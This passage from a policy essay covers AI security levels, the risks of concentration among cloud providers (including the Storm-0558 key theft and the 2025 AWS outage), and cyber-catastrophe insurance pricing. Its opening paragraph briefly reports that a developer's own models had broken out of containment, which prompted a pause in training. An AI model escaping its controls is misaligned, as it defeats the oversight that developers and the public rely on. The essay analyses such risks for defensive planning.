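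Security already delays some research. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It did so because its own models had broken out, not because of foreign spies, but many of the measures against both are the same, such as tighter network access and fewer permissions.

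### The dispute over a public programme

In IFP's proposal, Sella Nevo of RAND's 2024 team calls on the US government to lead a two-to-three-year effort to make SL5 possible. Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't do this alone. First, they bear only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state planted a backdoor to use in a war, for example, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

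Anthropic gives much the same reason for moving SL4 from its promises to its recommendations. A company has an interest in saying that it can't afford to go first, but the Gordon-Loeb example supports the same conclusion. Anthropic makes one exception. If it is building a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained.

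IFP wants to begin with a feasibility study of an SL5 data centre. The government would then build small pilot sites that only run finished models, followed by full-scale sites that it would own and run with private partners, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Developers wouldn't have to adopt SL5 right away, because the aim is to have the tools ready when they need them. Thiergart suggests cheaper incentives, such as lower electricity prices or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level.

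Doubters can point to the government's own security record. IAPS, which also thinks companies underinvest in security, notes that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems. The NSA would be central to any SL5 programme, yet Edward Snowden took a huge number of its secret files in 2013, and a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016. If the agency that knows the most about attacks can't protect its own secrets, paying it to protect an AI company's may not achieve much.

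That objection is stronger for algorithms than for weights. Research ideas, like files and hacking tools, fit on a memory stick. Model weights run to terabytes and need to be in only a few places, so their owner can help protect them by limiting outgoing data, an advantage the NSA didn't have. An SL5 programme could probably protect weights better than the government has protected its documents, while still losing many of the ideas behind them.

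Another objection is that a thief has less to gain from stealing a leading American model, because the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Thiergart replies that a close race makes sabotage more tempting, because a company that loses weeks at the wrong moment may never catch up. But that is a reason to protect training, which is the work the SL5 rules would slow most.

RAND warned in a separate report on the government's role in AI security that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small companies out and harm American competitiveness. It also doubted that companies could regulate themselves well enough while competing with each other.

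The early steps are much easier to justify than the full programme. A feasibility study and a pilot would cost a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars needed for the full programme. They could supply the missing figures, above all how much SL5 slows people down, although a pilot that only runs finished models would reveal little about the effect on research. IFP also wants government hackers to attack important AI systems every quarter, using physical break-ins and deception of staff as well as software flaws. If the hackers kept getting into the pilot site, that would be a good reason not to build the larger ones.

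## What concentration in a few cloud providers does to protection

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so much of their protection depends on the security their cloud providers choose to buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies they rent from. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the two developers had use of the equivalent of 2.9 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, nearly half of the five leading developers' combined total.

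### Who owns the computers

The research firm Synergy estimates that companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). By its estimates, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined 61% is almost the same as a year earlier, though Google gained three points and Amazon lost three. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, and CoreWeave had 2%.

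Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the largest share, around 25% of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Epoch AI bases these estimates on chipmakers' sales, company filings and analysts' reports, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. The five companies include Meta, which has no cloud division according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a developer looking for a large cloud provider has fewer choices than the list suggests.

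Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) treats a score above 2,500 as very concentrated. The cloud market scores about 1,350 on Synergy's figures, roughly the score of a market split equally among seven companies.

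The index can understate the risk because it leaves out what the companies have in common. Seven providers that rely on the same faulty software can fail together. Governments don't have a settled way to measure this. After an exercise about Chinese state attacks on three fictional allied countries, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law suggested that the US and its closest intelligence partners lead work on common definitions and metrics.

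### Why a large provider may be safer

Much of the cost of security is fixed. A team that looks for intruders, or a tool that checks firmware, costs roughly as much to build for one data centre as for fifty. A large provider can also afford to employ scarce specialists in defending against intelligence services, and enough of them to cover nights and holidays.

The Gordon-Loeb example gives a rough idea of the gain from concentration. A company with ten times as much to lose spends $31 million a year on security instead of $9 million, and its chance of a breach falls from 0.2% to about 0.06%. Ten separate smaller companies would spend $90 million a year between them, and each would still be about three times as likely to suffer a breach as the large one.

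This assumes that the provider bears its customers' losses, but it mostly doesn't. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that contracts provide little relief in a widespread outage. A provider that loses only some fees and reputation when its customers lose billions has less reason to spend the $31 million.

Large providers also see more attacks. Geer and colleagues give the example of antivirus companies, which notice a new virus sooner, and can then protect everyone else, when they monitor more computers. A study they cite found that antivirus products stopped 62% of malware at first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month. Seeing more attacks helps less against a state that builds a tool for one target and uses it once. It could still help against a group like Volt Typhoon, whose stolen logins might look normal at one customer but suspicious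 across twenty.

Custom chips are a more recent advantage. Google gets about three quarters of its AI computing from chips it designed itself, called TPUs, while the other hyperscalers depend mainly on Nvidia. Google can therefore fix a hardware weakness in its next design without waiting for a supplier, and most of its AI capacity would keep working if Nvidia's firmware had a flaw. TPUs aren't necessarily more secure than Nvidia's chips, because Google can make design mistakes too and outside researchers probably have fewer TPUs to take apart.

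### Why it may be more dangerous

A provider with more customers is a more valuable target. Geer and colleagues describe a formal model in which criminals have no reason to write viruses for Apple's Macs until Macs make up about a sixth of the market. Until then, Mac users are safer because attackers aren't interested in them.

The extra attention can cancel out better defences. In another of their examples, a small company stops 75% of attacks and a large provider stops 99.9%. If the small company would face one attack a year running its own systems, moving to the provider makes it safer only if the provider faces no more than 287 attacks a year. At 287 attacks, the provider's chance of stopping them all is also about 75% (0.999^287). If the small company would face two attacks a year, the limit is 575.

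The calculation assumes that one successful attack on the provider harms every customer, which is rarely true. It also fits an ordinary business better than an AI developer. A dentist's office loses its obscurity when it moves to a large cloud, but a state that wants OpenAI's models will look for them wherever they are.

Size also brings complexity. Geer and colleagues cite data from 300 companies showing that large firms took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to fix half of the software flaws that attackers had not yet exploited. However, unlike an ordinary large company, a cloud provider can often fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

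Customers can do little to check the provider's work. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), cloud companies do not always disclose flaws they can fix without customers' help. The Board was a panel of officials and outside experts that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents. Coyer and Alafriz add that smaller customers have little power to negotiate stronger safeguards.

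Unhappy customers may also find it hard to leave. A developer can copy its weights to a new provider in a few days, but it also needs tens of thousands of accelerators there, and software written for Google's chips must be adapted to run well on Nvidia's. Developers as large as OpenAI can at least bargain with their providers.

### Ten providers or one

Suppose ten independent providers each have a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs 10 units. Their combined expected loss is 10 × 1% × 10, or 1 unit a year. If a single provider serves everyone and has a 1% chance a year of losing 100 units, the expected loss is the same.

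The single provider loses everything once a century on average, while all ten independent providers would fail in the same year only once in 100 billion billion years. Even the chance of two or more of the ten failing in the same year is only 0.4%.

Suppose scale cuts the single provider's risk to 0.3%, close to the improvement in the Gordon-Loeb example. Suppose also that the ten providers all use the same faulty component, which accounts for half of each one's 1% risk and makes all ten fail when it fails.

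| Arrangement | Expected loss a year | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent providers, 1% each | 1 | 9.6% | Practically zero |
| One provider, 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| One provider, 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ten providers, 1% each, half of it from a shared component | 1 | 5.4% | 0.5% |

With the shared component, the ten providers are worse than the safer single provider on every measure. This result depends on how much of their risk the ten share. If the common component accounts for more than 0.3 points of each provider's 1%, the single provider has both a smaller chance of a total loss and a lower average loss. If it accounts for less, the choice depends on how much higher an average loss someone would accept to make a total loss less likely. An insurer or government that could absorb a loss of 10 but not 100 might reasonably accept a higher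 average, which is why insurers care so much about accumulation.

Companies often rely on the same components. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, which translated web addresses for other companies, disrupted 69 internet businesses that had little else in common, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike also disrupted many unrelated companies at once.

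A single provider can also reduce what its customers share. If it splits its service into ten sealed compartments with separate keys, software and staff, one break-in causes a loss of 10 units instead of 100. The number of providers therefore matters less than how many separate failures it would take to lose everything.

The example treats losses as additive, which is reasonable for outages but not always for theft. A state that would be satisfied with any leading model gets most of what it wants from the first one it steals. If ten providers held one leading model each, it would have a 9.6% chance a year of stealing at least one, compared with 1% if a single, equally secure provider held them all. Concentration therefore looks better for preventing that kind of theft than for preventing a general shutdown.

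A single developer faces the same trade-off. Suppose each provider has a 1% yearly chance of a disabling attack and a 1% yearly chance of a theft, all independent. If the developer keeps its weights at two providers instead of one, the chance that attacks disable every provider it uses in the same year falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that someone steals the weights rises from 1% to about 2%.

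### The stolen Microsoft key

The clearest case of a state exploiting a shared identity system came in 2023, when attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email. When a user logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other systems check the signature and let the user in. Anyone who has the key can sign tokens for any account it covers, without a password.

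Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business or government accounts, but Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key could therefore open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, anywhere in the world.

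The group used the key in May and June 2023 to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Wiz, a cloud security company, later concluded that the key could also sign passes for many other kinds of application.

The key was still valid because Microsoft, which had replaced its consumer keys by hand, stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. Stopping the replacements protected the service's availability but weakened confidentiality, and Microsoft apparently did not appreciate how much risk it was taking.

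Microsoft's size did not help it notice the theft. The State Department found the intrusion with an alert its own staff had written, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. British victims without that log had trouble checking Microsoft's account of the intrusion. Microsoft considered 46 explanations for how the group got the key, but when the Board reported in 2024, the company still didn't know how or when the group had stolen it.

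The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other large cloud companies already had controls Microsoft lacked. Google records the passes it issues in a database wherever it can, so a forged one has no matching record. Amazon ties each signed request to a specific action, and Oracle gives each customer its own pair of keys. That would make it much harder to turn a theft from one customer into a theft from everyone. Size alone can't explain Microsoft's failure, because companies of similar size had built better systems.

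Many of the victims might have been no safer running their own email. In early 2021, hackers linked to China exploited flaws in Exchange Server, the version of Microsoft's email software that customers run themselves, and they and other groups broke into tens of thousands of organisations. Exchange Online, the cloud version, was not affected. The 2021 victims ran separate systems that shared a faulty component, as in the last row of the table, and each had to install the fix itself. In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft fixed the flaw for everyone within about two weeks of the State Department's warning.

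The two cases involve the same supplier and the same country, but they don't show which arrangement is safer. The 2021 attack hit more organisations, while in 2023 the attackers could have read almost any account and chose a few hundred. A state that cared only about the most valuable targets would probably prefer the stolen key.

Microsoft's response since then is harder to judge. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, wrote of significant efforts by Microsoft to replace old systems and improve its basic security. But in January 2024, months after the stolen key came to light, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian group had entered its corporate email. It later said the same group had reached source code and internal systems.

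### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The Amazon outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 gives an idea of what an attacker could achieve, though no attacker caused it. It began in Northern Virginia, one of Amazon's most important regions. According to AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time to 2:20 pm the next day.

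The fault was in a program that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. For safety, Amazon ran three independent copies of the part that applies updates, but this allowed the copies to conflict. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address.

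Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them. It stalled when it tried to re-register them all at once. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this, and new virtual machines did not start normally until late the next morning. The fault had also disabled some internal tools engineers needed for the repair.

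Recamara's *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M* lists Snapchat, Fortnite, Roblox, Coinbase, Venmo and the doorbell company Ring among those affected by the outage. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Parametrix, which insures against such failures, estimates in *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million.

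Amazon's regions are supposed to be isolated from one another, and they largely were. Customers who had paid to keep copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But some customers elsewhere had trouble signing in for the first hour and a half, and users of one data-analysis service in every region could not run queries with ordinary logins because one step depended on Northern Virginia. As with Microsoft, an identity system was a weak point in the separation.

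Virtual machines that were already running kept working, so an AI training run could probably have continued. But servers in large clusters often fail, and if one of the run's servers had failed overnight, the operator might have been unable to start a replacement. A company that needed more machines to answer customers' requests would have had the same problem.

Amazon quickly turned off the faulty program worldwide until it could repair it, which was possible only because one company ran the same program everywhere. That uniformity means an attacker who found the flaw first might have been able to use it in one region after another. A deliberate attack would probably also last longer, because the attacker would be trying to undo the engineers' repairs.

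### The smaller GPU clouds

CoreWeave and its competitors make the market nominally less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest-growing second-tier providers. According to TechInsights' *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, Synergy expects GPU cloud revenue to reach almost $180 billion by 2030.

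They are less independent than they look, because they mostly buy the same Nvidia chips and depend on the same firmware. A serious flaw in that firmware could affect almost all of them at once, along with much of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They are therefore more like the ten providers with a shared component than the ten independent ones.

They also supply the hyperscalers. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (2026) says Microsoft and Google are among their biggest customers, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of this capacity to its own customers. A developer that chooses Microsoft for its security may end up with machines that another company runs, and might not know this unless its contract requires Microsoft to say so.

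The comparison with hyperscalers could go either way:

- **Size:** a GPU cloud spreads its security costs over fewer customers, and it needs to hire and train staff very quickly when its business triples in a year.
- **Simplicity:** it offers far fewer services than Amazon, so an attacker has fewer ways in. Large customers often rent whole clusters, which reduces the risk from strangers on the same machines.
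- **Chips:** it can't redesign Nvidia's products, though a large buyer can ask for changes.
- **Money:** Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and security is an easy budget to cut when nothing has gone wrong yet.

There isn't enough evidence to tell which of these matters most. Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips and who uses them, but not how much training takes place on GPU clouds. The Board's comparison of identity systems covered Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, so it doesn't show whether a GPU cloud gives each customer its own keys or would notice a forged pass. Large customers can demand inspections, but the results usually stay private. Even if no breaches of GPU clouds were publicly known, that would be weak evidence of security, because the companies are young and state attackers can go unnoticed for a long time.

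Mergers between cloud companies could add risk, because a buyer takes on any intruder already inside the company it acquires. Synergy expects some of the newer cloud companies to merge. Microsoft believes that when it bought the networking firm Affirmed Networks in 2020, Storm-0558 had already compromised an engineer's laptop there. Microsoft then gave that engineer a login to its corporate network. The Board advised large companies to look for intruders in businesses they acquire, because attackers may target the smaller company between the announcement of a deal and its completion.

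## How insurers price a rare cyber catastrophe

When thousands of an insurer's clients rent from the same few cloud companies, one attack can produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers can price ordinary claims from their own records. In 2024, US domestic insurers closed 9,941 cyber claims with a payment, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Nobody has records like that for cyber catastrophes, so insurers estimate the risk with a method they first used for hurricanes and earthquakes.

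### From scenarios to a loss curve

The insurer starts with a list of scenarios, such as a worm that spreads through a common operating system or a long outage at a large cloud provider. For each, it estimates how many clients would be affected, for how long, and how much their policies would pay.

Georgiou (2024), in *Triple threat*, describes a method for malware that the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re developed together. An example with invented numbers follows similar steps:

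1. A client has revenue of $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day.
2. An attack stops half its business for ten days. Its gross margin is 30%, so it loses about $4.1 million in profit.
3. Investigating the attack and restoring data cost another $1 million.
4. The policy makes the client pay the first $1 million itself, so the insurer owes about $4.1 million.
5. If the attack hits 5% of the insurer's 20,000 similar clients, the insurer owes $4.1 billion.

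Georgiou applied the method to the whole cyber insurance market, which collects $14 billion in premiums a year. A compromised software update cost insurers 200% of a year's premiums (about $28 billion), a self-spreading worm 247% (about $35 billion), and an attack on industries that rely on operational technology 92% (about $13 billion). The industrial attack did the most damage to each victim but cost insurers the least, because it hit fewer companies and each policy has a limit. Similarly, a state that shut down a single AI campus would probably ruin the owner but cause a loss that insurers as a group could bear.

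Georgiou chose extreme values and did not say how likely the scenarios were. An insurer needs those probabilities to set a price, so it uses software to simulate thousands of possible years, with an assumed frequency setting the chance that a scenario happens in each one. The insurer then ranks the years from worst to best. Out of 10,000 years, the 50th worst gives the 1-in-200-year loss and the 10th worst gives the 1-in-1,000-year loss. The return periods here are 200 and 1,000 years, the average time between losses of at least that size. Plotting the losses against their return periods produces the loss curve, and averaging all 10,000 years gives the average annual loss.

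The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office includes several such curves in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). One is for a ransomware worm that exploits a flaw in an operating system, and it covers 61 insurers that had earned $4.17 billion in cyber premiums. They lose nothing at a return period of 50 years, $3.3 billion at 100 years and $49 billion at 1,000 years. The average annual loss is only $239 million, about 6% of the premiums, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss would use up almost 12 years of premiums. Their actual losses would probably be lower, because the Treasury left out exclusions and reinsurance.

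### From the curve to a premium

The premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and the cost of capital. Capital is money that investors put at risk so that the insurer can pay if the disaster happens, and they want a return on it every year.

Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion layer, meaning a slice of a larger loss, such as the part between $4 billion and $5 billion. If the layer pays out in full once in 200 years on average, the expected loss is 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year. If the insurer must also back the full $1 billion with capital that costs 8% a year, that adds $80 million. The annual price is then $85 million before expenses, which is a rate on line (price divided by the layer's limit) of 8.5%.

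A large reinsurer can charge much less because it also covers Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as the cyber attack. The same capital can therefore back several contracts. If diversification cuts the capital for this layer to a fifth, or $200 million, the capital costs $16 million and the price falls to $21 million.

Both prices assume that the 1-in-200 estimate is right. The next table shows what the insurer should have charged if it was wrong.

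| True chance of a full payout | Expected loss a year | Price with capital for the whole limit | Price with capital for a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 | $20 million | $100 million | $36 million |
| 1 in 200 | $5 million | $85 million | $21 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $81 million | $17 million |

The highest probability in the table is twenty times the lowest, but the price rises by less than a quarter if the insurer holds capital for the whole limit, and roughly doubles if it holds capital for a fifth of it. How well the risk diversifies therefore affects the price more than the exact probability does. Underestimating the probability can still make the business barely profitable. If the insurer charges $21 million and the true chance is 1 in 50, it has $1 million a year left after expected losses, a return of 0.5% on its capital.

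Probability affects real prices more than the table suggests, because it also affects how much capital an insurer needs. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to get through all but the worst year in 200. A loss expected once in 1,000 years may add little to that amount, while a loss of the same size expected once in 50 years could add a lot.

### Why state attacks fit the method badly

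Insurers have almost no history to check the probabilities against. An executive at Guidewire, which makes one of the leading catastrophe models, argues that each year without a major cyber event is also evidence. This is true, but the evidence is weak. Ten quiet years in a row have a 95% chance of happening if the true annual risk is 1 in 200, and an 82% chance if it is 1 in 50. A quiet decade is therefore little help in deciding between the two, though the expected loss is four times higher at 1 in 50.

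Selling more policies spreads cyber risk much less than it spreads the risk of house fires, because clients that run the same flawed software can all suffer losses at once. The insurer has to diversify into other kinds of risk, but a war could undermine that. A conflict serious enough for a state to use its hidden access to American networks might also sink ships and crash share prices, just when the insurer needs its capital. If it had to hold capital for half the layer instead of a fifth, the price would rise from $21 million to $45 million.

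Unlike hurricanes, state attackers also choose when to strike. Suppose the chance of the attack is normally 0.1% a year, but once every 25 years a crisis raises it to 10%. The long-run average is about 0.5%, the same 1 in 200 as before. In the crisis year, though, the expected loss is $100 million, almost five times the $21 million premium. Most insurers can raise prices or withdraw when policies come up for renewal, so clients might lose their cover when they need it most.

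The time of day when an outage starts also affects how much damage it does. Georgiou notes that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 reached customers during the working day in Asia, and that a fix was available by the time American offices opened. An attacker trying to hurt the United States could instead start on a weekday morning in New York.

### How far the models disagree

Insurers mostly buy their catastrophe models from a few specialist firms. In *Behind the Firewall* (2025), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran three of these models on the same estimate of the world's cyber policies, worth $16.6 billion in premiums, and adjusted the settings to make the results comparable.

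| Model | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

CyberCube's estimated loss for a 1-in-50-year event is larger than the other two models' estimates for a 1-in-200-year event. Suppose the $1 billion layer pays out when insured losses worldwide reach about $24 billion. An insurer using Cyence would treat that as a 1-in-200-year event and charge $21 million, while one using CyberCube would treat it as roughly a 1-in-50-year event and charge $36 million.

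Guy Carpenter attributes the gap mainly to how many companies each model assumes an event would hit, and partly to how often it assumes events happen. Because there have been so few large claims, the modelling firms estimate both numbers using expert judgement. In the previous year's study, the 1-in-200 estimates ran from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, so the range has since moved up without narrowing. All of these results predate the spread of AI agents that can carry out most of an attack.

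The models' estimates differ most for cloud outages. CyberCube estimates that a catastrophic outage would cost about as much as the worst ransomware attack, while Moody's puts the cost much lower. Their estimates for data theft are closer because there have been many cases. Those cases involve thefts such as stolen customer records, so the estimates are little guide to what an insurer would pay if a state copied an AI model's weights.

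The Treasury got another estimate by asking insurers what they would owe, under policies eligible for the federal terrorism insurance programme, after a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. They reported about $1.6 billion for property damage and injured workers and about $12.9 billion for cyber losses. Small insurers did not take part, so the total is probably a little low. Most of the insured losses from an attack on a cloud data centre would therefore come from its customers' policies, and an insurer could owe a great deal even if it did not insure the building.

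### Economic losses and insured losses

The largest published figures are for economic losses, of which insurers would pay only a small part. In October 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which a cyber attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that insurance covers only about 1% of economic losses from cyber incidents. That share of the Lloyd's scenario would be $35 billion, which happens to fall within the range of the three models. The share in a real disaster could be quite different, though it was close to 1% for the WannaCry worm of 2017, with an estimated $60 million insured out of $4 billion in losses.

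CrowdStrike's faulty update is the closest thing insurers have had to a real test. It crashed more than 8 million Windows machines worldwide. Within a week, CyberCube estimated the insured loss at up to $1.5 billion, a figure the Federal Insurance Office also cites. That is at most about 9% of a year's global cyber premiums, which is uncomfortable for insurers but far from a catastrophe.

Insurers were lucky that the outage was short. Guy Carpenter reports that companies restored 90% of the affected systems within 12 hours. Policies usually start paying for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, so many victims could claim little or nothing. A client with a 12-hour waiting period gets no payment for a 12-hour outage but is covered for nine and a half days of a ten-day one. An attacker who disabled the same machines on purpose would have tried to keep them down. Insurers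 were similarly lucky with the Amazon outage of October 2025.

### Falling prices and rising claims

NAIC puts US cyber premiums at $9.14 billion in 2024, down 7% from 2023 and the first fall it has recorded. Premiums grew by nearly 11% in 2025, according to the ratings agency Fitch. But *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that the number of policies rose by about 34%, so the average premium per policy fell by about 17%. Some of that fall may be because more small companies bought cover. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026.

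The cyber market is still small beside other kinds of business insurance. The Treasury counts $1.9 trillion in total cyber limits in the United States, against $159 trillion for commercial property. In slightly older data, 147 insurers collected $4.79 billion for $1.94 trillion of cyber limits, a rate on line of about 0.25%. This is far below the 2.1% in the example because even a disaster would exhaust only a small share of the policies. The Treasury's 1-in-1,000-year worm would cost less than 3% of the limits in its analysis.

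The average cyber claim from US clients with at least $1 billion in revenue rose from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Yet Global Finance's *Cyber Insurance* reports that insurance prices are roughly 30% below their mid-2022 peak.

Prices have fallen largely because insurers are competing for profitable business. In 2024 Chubb, the largest US cyber insurer, paid or set aside 36% of its cyber premiums for claims and related legal costs. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* also credits faster detection of attacks and stricter security requirements for clients. US price cuts are already slowing, so the agency thinks a gradual return to higher prices is more likely than several years of losses followed by a sharp correction.

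Catastrophe cover is especially easy to underprice. The insurer in the example keeps its whole $21 million premium in 199 years out of 200. A rival that charges $10 million for the same layer will look almost as successful until a disaster happens. Fitch warns about newcomers that expand quickly without enough claims experience.

### Reinsurers and catastrophe bonds

Insurers pass much of the risk to reinsurers. According to research cited by NAIC, they passed on 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums in 2022. Global Finance reports about 39% for early 2026, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Most of this reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every premium and every claim. Insurers are buying more excess-of-loss cover, which pays only above an agreed amount and is closer to the $1 billion layer in the example.

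The price of this reinsurance has fallen by about 32% after adjusting for risk, according to Global Finance. A reinsurer that cut the $21 million price by that much would collect about $14 million and earn less than 5% on its capital instead of 8%. Some reinsurers could probably cut prices because they had been charging more than they needed to, but premiums alone aren't enough to identify which ones.

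Reinsurance is also concentrated. The five largest cyber reinsurers hold about 62% of the market and the ten largest 87%, according to NAIC. Reinsurers pass on little of the risk, so a few companies would absorb much of the loss from a catastrophe. If one or two of them stopped selling cyber cover after a bad year, many insurers would have to cut back too.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors pay the full amount into a secure account at the start. They receive a coupon made up of the interest on that money plus a premium from the insurer. If an event meets the bond's trigger, the insurer takes some or all of the investors' money.

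A bond resembles the $85 million case because investors put up the whole limit. If they wanted 8% for the use of their money, a 1-in-200 bond would have to pay 8.5% on top of interest. The cyber bonds that insurers sold to institutional investors in late 2023 paid roughly 9% to 13% on top of interest. Investors also spread their risks, so in principle they could accept less, but they know little about cyber catastrophes, and their money can stay locked up for a long time while slow claims develop.

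Some bonds pay according to the insurer's own losses, others according to the losses of the whole industry, and parametric bonds pay when a measured event passes a set threshold. Hannover Re's $35 million Cumulus Re bond, the only new cyber bond of 2026 up to mid-July, is parametric and pays after a major cloud outage. A parametric bond can pay quickly, and if its terms depend only on the outage, nobody has to prove who caused it. But the payment may not match the actual loss, and a bond triggered by an outage would not pay for the theft of model weights, which does not interrupt service.

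Fitch's figures imply that the cyber bond market still totals only about $900 million, or 2% to 4% of the 1-in-200-year losses in the three models. S&P Global Ratings says the market is small mainly because reinsurance is plentiful and cheap, so insurers have little reason to issue bonds. The market could grow if losses rose and reinsurers became more selective.

Some brokers want to make cyber cover cheaper by combining it with cover for other risks. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* describes a proposal to let cyber and natural catastrophes share one limit, which could cut prices by about 25%. The saving comes from insuring less, because a buyer hit by a hurricane and a cyber attack in the same year could use the limit only once.

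### Whether premiums reward better defence

Insurance would give operators a financial reason to protect themselves if insurers charged careful companies less, but early research found that few did so in any detail. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones, 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many policies used simple flat rates, others adjusted the price for the client's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of specific security measures. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a report for the British think tank RUSI, concluded that insurance had improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped.

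Insurers have since raised prices and tightened their requirements, following a wave of ransomware, and both NAIC and S&P say that insurers look closely at clients' security. Global Finance reports anecdotal evidence that poorly defended companies pay much more for cover or can't get it at all. The threat of refusal may be a stronger incentive than a discount, since customers and lenders often expect a company to have insurance. Severe claims became less common as requirements tightened, but companies also had other reasons to improve their defences, so it is hard to tell how much insurers contributed.

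Even a perfectly informed insurer would offer only a small discount for protection against rare disasters. Suppose the buyer of the $1 billion layer halves the chance of a payout, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. The expected loss falls by $2.5 million a year. If the insurer still has to hold the same capital, the price falls from $85 million to $82.5 million, or from $21 million to $18.5 million. The defence is worth far more than that to a company whose losses would go well beyond its cover, but its premium won't reflect the extra benefit.

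Insurance could also make companies less careful about security, though the effect is probably small for very large losses. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a company facing a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss did best by spending $9 million a year on security. If it bought $500 million of cover at a price that did not depend on its defences, its best level of spending would fall only to about $8.5 million, because it would still bear 90% of the loss.

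## Exclusions for war and state-backed attacks

The prices calculated so far assume that the insurer pays whenever a loss is large enough. But it may refuse to pay after a state attack, because many policies exclude war and newer cyber policies often exclude some government hacking too. Insurers rewrote these clauses after a long dispute over NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017.

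### Merck, Mondelez and the old war clause

NotPetya reached the American drug company Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the malware infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck had 26 property policies that covered corrupted data as well as physical damage. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) puts Merck's claim at more than $1.4 billion.

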